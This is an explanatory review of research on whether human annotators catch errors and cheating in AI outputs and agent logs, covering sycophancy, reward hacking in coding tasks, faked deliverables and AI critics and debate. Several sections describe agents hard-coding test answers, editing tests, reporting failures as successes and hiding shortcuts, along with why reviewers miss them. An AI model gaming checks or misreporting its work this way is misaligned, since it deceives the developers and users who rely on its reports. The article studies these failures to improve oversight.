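Both models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and current models would answer far more of these questions correctly. Annotators would see fewer wrong answers, but they might still accept as large a share of them, as with programming answers from newer chatbots. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human evaluators and a current model.

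Newer models still present failures as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts by AI agents at simulated customer-service tasks. The share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. The share was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. No human evaluators took part, so the figures measure how often a false report would reach a person, but not how often the person would believe it.

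Wen and colleagues also had no group with more time, so their experiment cannot show how many more errors people would have caught with an hour. Evaluators used all three minutes allowed for reading-comprehension questions and over nine of the ten allowed for programs, so the limits probably mattered.

### Twenty minutes and a search engine

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing annotators who have more time. They paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right. The researchers asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final verdict.

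GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also received research suggestions written by the AI. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without looking anything up would have done slightly better than either group.

Research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias: participants found support for some of the claims in an answer and let it raise their confidence in the conclusion. A little of that is reasonable. Suppose that an answer makes ten claims, that a wrong answer contains one false claim, and that someone who is 75% sure of the answer checks four of the ten. If all four are true, they should become about 83% sure:

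$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6} \approx 0.83$$

But checking a wrong answer this way would reveal the false claim four times in ten, and participants' confidence should then drop sharply. Their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 50%. Instead, it rose, so either they looked in the wrong places or they explained away what they found. On questions that mislead GPT-4, the easiest web pages to find may also mislead people.

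Offering more money and time did not obviously help. A later group of 39 participants could earn another $15 for most of the questions they got right and had explicit permission to go beyond 20 minutes. Few took longer, and the group's accuracy was much the same as that of earlier participants. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this is at most a hint that seeing an answer first holds back the best researchers.

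An earlier experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how people catch errors. Each of 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had previously got one of the four wrong, and spent about seven minutes on each. Only 72 favoured the right answer to that question in the end. The other 62% accepted the wrong answer or stayed undecided. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant had usually drawn contradictory statements out of it or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Contradictions also disappeared as a clue when Wen and colleagues trained their reading model.

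Neither experiment compared a model before and after training on human approval, so the results cannot show whether such training makes errors harder to catch. The participants also generally lacked expertise in the subjects, and even with 20 minutes and a search engine, they did no better than if they had simply trusted the AI. The results are weaker evidence about annotators who know the subject and lack only time.

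### The summariser that copied

Several years earlier, a model had learned to exploit annotators' checking habits. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators at the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times for each type of text.

The researchers called the resulting models "smart copiers". The models mostly copied whole sentences from the original and skipped irrelevant opening remarks. Annotators clearly preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to summaries made by simply copying an article's first three sentences.

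The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, so copying was a safe way to score well. Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that some annotators checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. This shortcut is sensible when there are many summaries to judge, since finding a sentence in the original takes far less time than checking a paraphrase against it. But the shortcut also favours summaries that don't rephrase or condense anything.

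The copying did only mild harm, and a few well-chosen sentences can serve a reader quite well. The Reddit summariser's summaries were also often inaccurate when the researchers collected all their comparisons before training, instead of continuing to collect them as the model changed. But anyone who compared a summary with the original could see the copying, and some annotators looked for it and counted it in the summary's favour.

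Wen and colleagues warned against using the same annotators to train a model and then evaluate it. High approval from those annotators proves that the model has learned to satisfy them, but not that their judgements capture what matters. Developers often guard against this by reading a few outputs themselves, but the researchers note that developers are also human and may overlook the same convincing errors.

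### When testers felt that something was off

Testers at OpenAI did notice something before the company began releasing a flawed update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

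Before a release, experienced OpenAI staff spend a lot of time talking with the new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said this version felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy at this stage. It released the update because users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

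The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user tests overrule the testers. That seems right in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't said how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If this happens with most updates, a vague doubt is weak evidence against several good measurements, and a company that acted on every such doubt would release very little.

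The case is still evidence that people can notice subtle faults. These testers knew how the model was supposed to behave and had long, open-ended conversations with it. An annotator comparing two replies would have been much less likely to notice the fault, because a warm, encouraging reply can be suitable on its own and the problem was how often the model gave one. The users who tried the update liked the same behaviour.

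Some of the pressure towards flattery probably also came from users. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good.

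### Convincing errors and perverse solutions

Most of this evidence is about wrong answers, which are not the same as perverse solutions. A convincing error fails the criterion, and the annotator believes that it passes. A perverse solution does pass, but in a way that defeats the criterion's purpose. Suppose the criterion for a legal memo is that it should cite plenty of real cases:

| | Serves the purpose | Defeats the purpose |
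|---|---|---|
| **Meets the criterion** | A memo with many relevant cases | Perverse solution: a memo with many real but irrelevant cases |
| **Fails the criterion** | A sound memo that cites few cases | Convincing error: a memo whose cases look real but are invented |

*EvilGenie* (2025), which tests whether AI models exploit the way their code is scored, counts "legitimate but incorrect" solutions separately from exploits. These make up between 21% and 56% of the total in the results it reports. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited the scoring less often. But the paper cannot rule out that the exploits have moved to harder tasks, where a human checker would presumably find them harder to recognise.

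The same output can be a convincing error by one criterion and a perverse solution by another. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether each program was correct, so a broken program that evaluators accepted was a convincing error. The criterion in training was passing the two easiest tests, so a program that passed both but failed on harder inputs was a perverse solution. The 47.9% false approval rate for programs therefore roughly measures how often people approve perverse solutions when they judge directly whether a program serves its purpose and are paid more for judging correctly. An annotator whose guideline said only that a program should pass its tests would have had to approve all of these perverse solutions.

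That is the main reason to expect perverse solutions to be harder to catch than wrong answers. An annotator looking for an error knows what would count as one and can check the answer against a source or an answer key. A perverse solution passes every check in the guideline, so spending longer on those checks only makes the annotator more confident in it. To catch it, the annotator has to ask what the guideline was for. The people who judged the copied summaries had all the information they needed to do this, but they generally chose the copies.

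Perverse solutions can also be easier to catch. Someone who has never studied law might still wonder why a memo about a lease cites a dozen cases about shipping, whereas a wrong answer about a 3,700-word passage looks no stranger than a right one to someone who hasn't read the passage. OpenAI's testers could tell that something was off without being able to say which rule the model had broken. But a reaction like that affects training only if the annotator can record it, and annotators who can only choose between two outputs can't report that both are strange.

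## Judging long pieces of work by AI agents

An AI agent works through a task by itself in many steps, opening files, running programs and searching the web. An annotator who judges its work may see only the finished result, or also the log of each step. The result can look right even though the agent reached it in a way its developer would reject. Reading the log may reveal this but takes a long time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, many of the logs from its safety tests contain dozens of pages of text.

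### Judging the finished work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare AI and human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Graders saw the request, any reference files and the finished documents, spreadsheets or slides, which were not labelled as AI or human work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first review of a task averaged 109 minutes, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the work.

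Despite this care, graders agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader prefers a deliverable and the other calls a tie. Graders who chose at random and never called a tie would score 50%. Other experts later re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and rated GPT-5's version better 23% of the time. Graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

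Appearance probably explains some of the graders' choices. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. New instructions to the model, mostly about checking layout, removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care about layout too, but a grader can judge it much faster than they can judge the figures in a spreadsheet.

In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged AI agents' attempts at 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture and product design. They decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, using a professional's version as a reference. On average, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes, while the project had taken the professional 28.9 hours.

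The evaluators could work this quickly because most of the AI work was plainly unusable. Some files were corrupt, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, but properly accepting a deliverable means checking all of it. Mazeika and colleagues expected reviews to take longer and agreement between evaluators to fall as agents improved.

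| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index: accept or reject | Remote Labor Index: better of two AI versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to do the work | 404 minutes | 28.9 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time to judge it | 109 minutes (first review) | 11.4 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
| Agreement | 71%, with half credit for ties | 94.4% | 56.9% exact, about 75% with half credit for ties |

The 94.4% agreement is high partly because evaluators rejected nearly everything. If each evaluator accepted 5% of deliverables, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.41. Two evaluators would both accept only 28% of the deliverables that at least one of them accepted. To guard against mistaken acceptances, Mazeika and colleagues checked every accepted deliverable themselves. They also rechecked 50 comparisons and found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

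When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the figure at 15.8% in July 2026. If evaluators accept 16% of deliverables, they would agree only 73% of the time by chance, so the original 94.4% agreement rate is a poor guide to how well they agree about newer agents. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, was still quoting that rate on its leaderboard that month.

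Mazeika and colleagues also found direct evidence of perverse solutions in early trials for the index, when they gave evaluators a detailed rubric for each project. A deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards. They replaced the rubrics with the question about a reasonable client, which asks whether the work serves its purpose.

One project asked for a floor plan of a home and photorealistic renders of its redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model, so it should show what the model contains. GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen, untextured 3D model and used an image generator to make a good-looking "render". To catch the fake, an evaluator has to know that the picture should match the model and take the time to open the 3D file and compare them.

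### Finding the faulty step in a log

When an agent fails, its developer wants to know where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts answer this for 184 logs from systems in which several agents work together. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $Z(\tau)$ is 1 when a run $\tau$ fails and 0 when it succeeds, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected, the mistake is decisive when

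$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Annotators have to imagine how the agent's run would have gone with the mistake corrected, which is harder than spotting the mistake. They may also have to visit the web pages the agent used and check whether it overlooked the information or the information wasn't there.

The experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Long logs took more time than this average, because about two-thirds of the logs had ten steps or fewer, while the longest had 130. The researchers left out many runs by one system because its logs were too long and complex to annotate.

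Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and the experts disagreed about some of these before discussing them. Under their guidelines, they had to name one responsible agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Some final labels may therefore be negotiated choices among several plausible answers.

The task in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was broader. Four annotators with expertise in software engineering and debugging marked every error they could find in 148 logs. Labelling a log took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to 110–120 minutes per log. Nobody checked the agents' statements against sources outside the log, which would have added more time.

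In a sample of 63 logs, checkers changed the labels on just over 5% of steps, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But most steps contained no error. If the sample was typical, checkers made about one change for every six steps that contained an error. Many of the changes concerned statements the agent made without evidence, which are easy to miss. Checkers who can see an earlier annotator's label may also be inclined to accept it, so true agreement could be lower.

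*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the *TRAIL* labels as inconsistent. Annotators sometimes marked related errors at the step where the model wrote something and sometimes at the step where a tool ran. They also had to choose between "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", whose definitions overlap heavily.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow and annotators have help. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators searched each log for the critical error, and their kappa was 0.91 on one set of customer-service tasks. They were given details of how the run had failed and the same suggestions from AI models, which may account for some of the agreement.

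Crowdworkers did far worse on vaguer questions. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 workers read conversations between agents, taking 10 to 40 minutes each, and answered four yes-or-no questions about how the agents influenced each other. On the 53 conversations that two people rated, the two raters agreed on 68% of answers, with a kappa of 0.27. The workers earned at least the UK living wage for their time, so pressure to finish quickly probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

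The most thorough procedures take a lot of labour. Six computer science graduate students labelled logs for *OSReward* (2026), which tests whether AI judges can tell if an agent operating a computer has succeeded. They tried the applications themselves, replayed each log step by step and wrote down the reasons for their labels. Three students judged each log, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

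In most of these studies, annotators knew that the agent had failed, or had good reason to look for an error. For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators began with the output of a failed test and worked backwards, asking at each step what earlier decision had caused the problem. An agent that passes the tests by cheating leaves no failed test to start from. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, such a run has no decisive error, because it counts as a success.

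### Labelling cheating in coding logs

Coding agents sometimes pass tests without solving the problem. They may edit the tests, store the expected answers in the program, or add special cases for the test inputs. People who check short logs for such cheating usually agree on whether it happened.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 among three software engineers who independently reviewed logs that AI agents had written to include cheating or honest work. The conditions were favourable, since the engineers knew what to look for, the final logs averaged only 26 messages, and about half of them contained cheating. Annotators who rarely encounter cheating would probably miss more of it.

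The engineers rejected about 19% of the samples, more often when the supposed cheat was subtle or open to interpretation, and the researchers removed the rejected samples. Some of these were presumably unrealistic, but others may have contained cheats that the engineers failed to recognise. Removing those would make the remaining dataset easier than real work.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports similar results for unscripted coding runs. One annotator, who could not see the existing labels, judged 305 runs and agreed with those labels 97.0% of the time on whether the agent had taken a shortcut. Agreement on the exact type of shortcut was 78.5%, and disagreements often arose because stored answers were hard to distinguish from special cases. That confusion matters little if the developer would reject both. A more serious limitation is that the labels came largely from an AI judge and the annotator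 used a language model to help read the code, so the judge and the annotator could have missed the same shortcuts.

It is harder to judge whether an agent was trying to hide what it did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a person read the agent's reasoning in 150 confirmed cases of cheating and called 24% deceptive. GPT-5.5 called 35% of a larger set deceptive and agreed with the person on 87% of the shared cases (kappa 0.70).

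People also disagree about what counts as cheating when the test is faulty. Some problems in *EvilGenie* have several correct answers, but the tests accept only one, sometimes chosen arbitrarily, so an agent may be able to pass only by storing the expected answer. The human reviewer and an AI judge sometimes classified programs that did this differently, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that nearly all of the AI's classifications were reasonable.

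Less is known about what reviewers overlook, because they label work "honest" when they all miss the cheating in it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published 103 logs in which agents had cheated without being told to. It found them by looking for implausible scores, searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit", and classifying logs with AI, and people then reviewed each one. In one log, an agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model. Instead, it linked to the original model and presented that as the trained one. If an agent cheated its way to a believable score and described its work in ordinary terms, checking scores and searching for suspicious words would not reveal the cheating.

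METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 logs it presumed harmless and did not review by hand, or roughly 490, have the wrong label. Some of these would show other behaviour, such as giving up early.

### A program that recognises its tests

Suppose a courier company asks an agent for a program that finds the shortest route through up to 20 stops. The agent can see a file of 12 tests, each with a list of stops and the correct distance. Its first program is correct but too slow. It then writes one that stores the answers to the 12 tests. For any other input, the new program builds a route by repeatedly choosing the nearest unvisited stop, a method that runs quickly but often gives a longer route than necessary.

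The times below are rough estimates for a competent programmer:

| What the reviewer sees | What it reveals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The result | All 12 tests pass, and the program returns sensible-looking routes | 1 minute, or 15 with three new tests |
| The code changes (150 lines) | A table of 12 distances labelled "common routes", and a simple method for everything else | 15 minutes, plus 5 to compare the table with the tests |
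| The full log (150 steps) | The slow first attempt, the moment the agent opened the test file, and the copying of the answers | About 3 hours to read closely |

A reviewer who sees only the result has to run new tests and know the right answers to them. Four stops can be visited in only 24 orders, so the reviewer can work out the shortest route by hand. But the simple method is often right on such small problems. If it finds the shortest route 70% of the time, it will pass all three of three new tests 34% of the time. It is more likely to fail with 20 stops, but the reviewer can't easily tell that a route is 5% too long.

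The cheat is much easier to find in the code changes, although the label "common routes" makes the table look innocent, because programs often store answers that will be needed again. A reviewer who accepts this explanation will approve the program. Comparing the table with the test file would show that the stored answers are exactly the 12 being tested.

The three hours for reading the log assume the same pace as the *TRAIL* annotators, who spent 40 minutes on software logs averaging 33 steps. A reviewer who already suspects the table could search the log for the test file's name and find the copying within a few minutes. That would show how the table was made, but the code alone is enough to reject the program. METR found that access to models' reasoning made little difference to how well AI monitors detected cheating, and suspects this is because cheating is visible in outputs such as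 code.

A less blatant program would be harder to reject. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's solutions relied on patterns in the test cases and also passed the hidden tests, which had the same patterns. One could call such a program an honest best effort that happens to work on the available tests. The reviewer has to understand the problem well enough to think of an input that breaks the program, because there are no stored answers to point to.

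### When only the log shows the fault

Sometimes the final code contains nothing suspicious. Suppose an agent has to predict share prices from data that contain no useful pattern. It tries 50 models, each with a 2% chance of scoring well by luck, and submits the best. The chance that at least one scores well is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. A reviewer who sees only the winning model and its score can't know about the other 49, but the log lists them all.

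*BAITBENCH* (2026), which offers agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a type of task where the log was essential for detecting cheating. Two AI judges agreed that agents had cheated in 41 runs, and in every one the evidence came from the sequence of steps rather than from directly visible code. The paper cautions that this does not measure how often a human would notice the cheating. A person would have to connect steps that each look harmless, such as repeatedly keeping whichever version had the best visible score.

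Reading the log can also reveal poor work behind a correct result. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful coding runs involved problems such as blind retries or missing checks. These problems may not matter to a customer who needs one working program, but they should matter to a developer who uses the judgement for training, because approving the result also rewards the blind retries that produced it.

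## What helps annotators find more faults

Annotators can't spend three hours reading the log of every task, so developers have looked for ways to help them find more faults in the time they have, while still leaving the judgement to a person. Some developers give annotators an AI model, which may flag possible faults, present arguments for an answer or gather evidence. Others change the instructions, the form annotators fill in, or the mix of work they receive.

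### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to list everything wrong with short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The annotators who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults, and took longer only because they had more to write down.

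To test whether annotators' lists were longer only because they accepted bad suggestions, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when annotators worked alone and 71% when they had critiques, so the additional criticisms were not mostly spurious.

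Even with help, annotators missed more than half of the planted faults, and the largest gains were in minor ones. The benefit may also be smaller when annotators choose between two outputs, as most do. When Saunders and colleagues tested this, critiques written by people made annotators more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. A critique that doesn't change the annotator's choice has no effect on a reward model trained only on choices.

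Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, so haste was probably not the main problem. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

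Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT, but more than contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second annotators rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

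This fourfold difference probably overstates how much critiques helped people notice faults. CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the 24% group as suspicious, so they probably contained more faults to begin with. Some people may also have accepted a false criticism. Still, McAleese and colleagues found hundreds of apparent errors in data that had already passed a human check, and most of that data was unrelated to the code CriticGPT was trained on.

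### Newer critics and their false alarms

Later systems can inspect much more of a program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer from OpenAI that can read a project's whole codebase and run the code. These abilities helped it find more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for code changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent.

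These figures show that many comments were useful. They don't show how many faults the reviewer missed, or how many people would have found without it. OpenAI also chose to let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people tend to ignore a noisy tool. If a comment has probability $p$ of being correct, a correct comment saves $S$ minutes, checking it takes $V$ minutes, and a false alarm costs another $F$ minutes, the comment is worth making when

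$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment about a bug that would waste ten hours is then worth making if it has even a 2.5% chance of being right, while one about a fault that would waste only ten minutes needs a 75% chance. Weighing comments this way is sensible for everyday programming, but it depends on knowing how much harm a fault would do. A perverse solution whose harm isn't yet apparent will look like a minor fault, so a tool that uses this rule may not report it.

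*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently reject correct code and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. The models can also accept faulty code and give persuasive explanations that don't faithfully justify their verdict.

The best controlled evidence on how people use AI-written code reviews comes from an older model, GPT-4. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted faults, some with the help of a GPT-4 review. Those given a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it raised and reported more minor faults than developers working alone, but they did not report more of the serious ones. They also saved no time. Even developers given a review that correctly listed every planted fault, and was presented as automatic, saved no time, because they still had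 to understand and check each comment. A current model would probably find more of the serious faults, but people would still need time to check its claims.

Another approach is to add critiques of critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model answered 46% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions correctly. People were right 53% of the time when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued the critiques. If there were 128 judgements at each level, which would fit these percentages, critiquing the critiques added only about four correct answers.

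### Hearing both sides

In a debate, two people or AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that lying will be harder than exposing a lie. In the first tests, human judges did about as well without the arguments as with them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments.

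Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the stories and reveal short quotations, which the judges knew were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate had no advantage.

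A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The debaters used GPT-4 Turbo and chose the most persuasive of 16 possible arguments. The researchers had selected the 21 judges from 30 candidates based on how well they agreed with others and explained their decisions.

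Both experiments gave debate a favourable setting, because the judges could not read the story and the quotations gave them information they could not otherwise get. Annotators usually have the output in front of them but lack the time or knowledge to check it. Time pressure could also weaken a debate. In a third of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning.

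More recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

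The rise after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final score was only moderately better than guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people read debates and 80 had a single adviser, too few to be confident that the two groups' final scores really differed. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

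Debate may mainly make people less inclined to believe an AI. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the AI. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. They did better on questions the AI had got wrong, but not reliably better overall.

None of these experiments tested perverse solutions, and a debate about one could easily overlook what is wrong with it. Suppose two models debate which of two legal memos better meets a rubric that rewards citations. The model defending the sound memo gains little by pointing out that the other memo cites irrelevant cases, but this would be its best argument if the question were which memo would help the client.

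### Evidence without a verdict

People seem to use an AI's help better when they see the evidence it found without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident:

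| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing people everything helped most when the assistant was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. Search results and quotations were the only help that reliably improved overall accuracy. Showing two opposing arguments from the AI had no clear effect, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

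The benefit disappeared as the crowdworkers gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. By then, quotations made no measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and adding the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. A developer who tests an aid only on newcomers may therefore keep using it after it starts to reduce accuracy.

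### Changing the task

Telling people what kind of fault to look for can help a great deal. In a study reported in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), several developers missed a well-known, easily detected security flaw, but many of those who were then told that a flaw was present found it. *Less is More* (2022) tested whether a security checklist helps more than asking reviewers to focus on security. Asking alone improved detection, and the checklist added no clear benefit, even when tailored to the code. If this holds for AI outputs, a short reminder to ask whether an answer serves the user's purpose might help as much as a long checklist.

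Rubrics split an overall preference into separate criteria, which makes it harder for an annotator to ignore accuracy because an answer reads well. But there seems to be no published experiment on whether annotators catch more planted faults with a rubric than when they give an overall preference. There is some evidence that rubrics have a drawback, since the Remote Labor Index dropped its detailed rubrics after finding that unprofessional work could satisfy them.

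Requiring a written justification should make it harder for annotators to click through without reading. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) goes further. Its annotators criticise a video caption, and a model rewrites the caption based on their criticism. A vague or false criticism tends to produce a bad caption, so annotators have a reason to be precise. The paper argues that this also makes them identify every error, which seems too strong, since annotators can't criticise an error they don't notice. Direct evidence that justifications improve detection is lacking.

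Written comments can also leave out part of what a person thinks. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from four reviewers' comments on a research paper. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anyone who read only the comments could have missed how strongly one reviewer objected, so developers should keep both the score and the explanation.

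A separate "something is wrong here" button would let annotators report faults that no criterion covers or that both outputs share. It would also preserve objections that a majority vote discards. The argument for it is strong, but no published trial seems to have measured how many more faults it finds or how many false reports it produces. Someone also needs the time to investigate vague reports and the authority to act on them, as OpenAI found when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

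Developers could also save annotators' time for doubtful items. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people, who saw the AI's quotations and voted. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. The experiment did not test whether people do better with a longer time limit, but the same approach could free up time for longer limits where they are most needed.

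When people review only the verdicts the AI is unsure of, they never see its confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged without human review, and that these mistakes made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how common such mistakes are.

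Planting faults could counter people's tendency to overlook rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, adding 100 planted faults raises the share from 1% to 10% and the workload by a tenth. In visual search experiments, short bursts of frequent targets helped but also led to more false alarms. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with annotators of AI outputs. OpenAI's inserted bugs show that people can create realistic faults, though those bugs tended to be more severe and harder to spot than the ones annotators had caught in ordinary work. Annotators might also get better at finding only the kinds of faults that were planted.

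### When the aid misses the fault

Any aid that points to particular faults can draw attention away from others. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone commented on widely varying parts of a program, while those with an automatic review mostly kept to the places it mentioned. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the review is good, but fewer people then search the places where it found nothing.

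People also adopt an aid's opinions when no answer is clearly right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's, but didn't make them faster. Language models scored much higher when tested against labels made with suggestions than against labels from people working alone.

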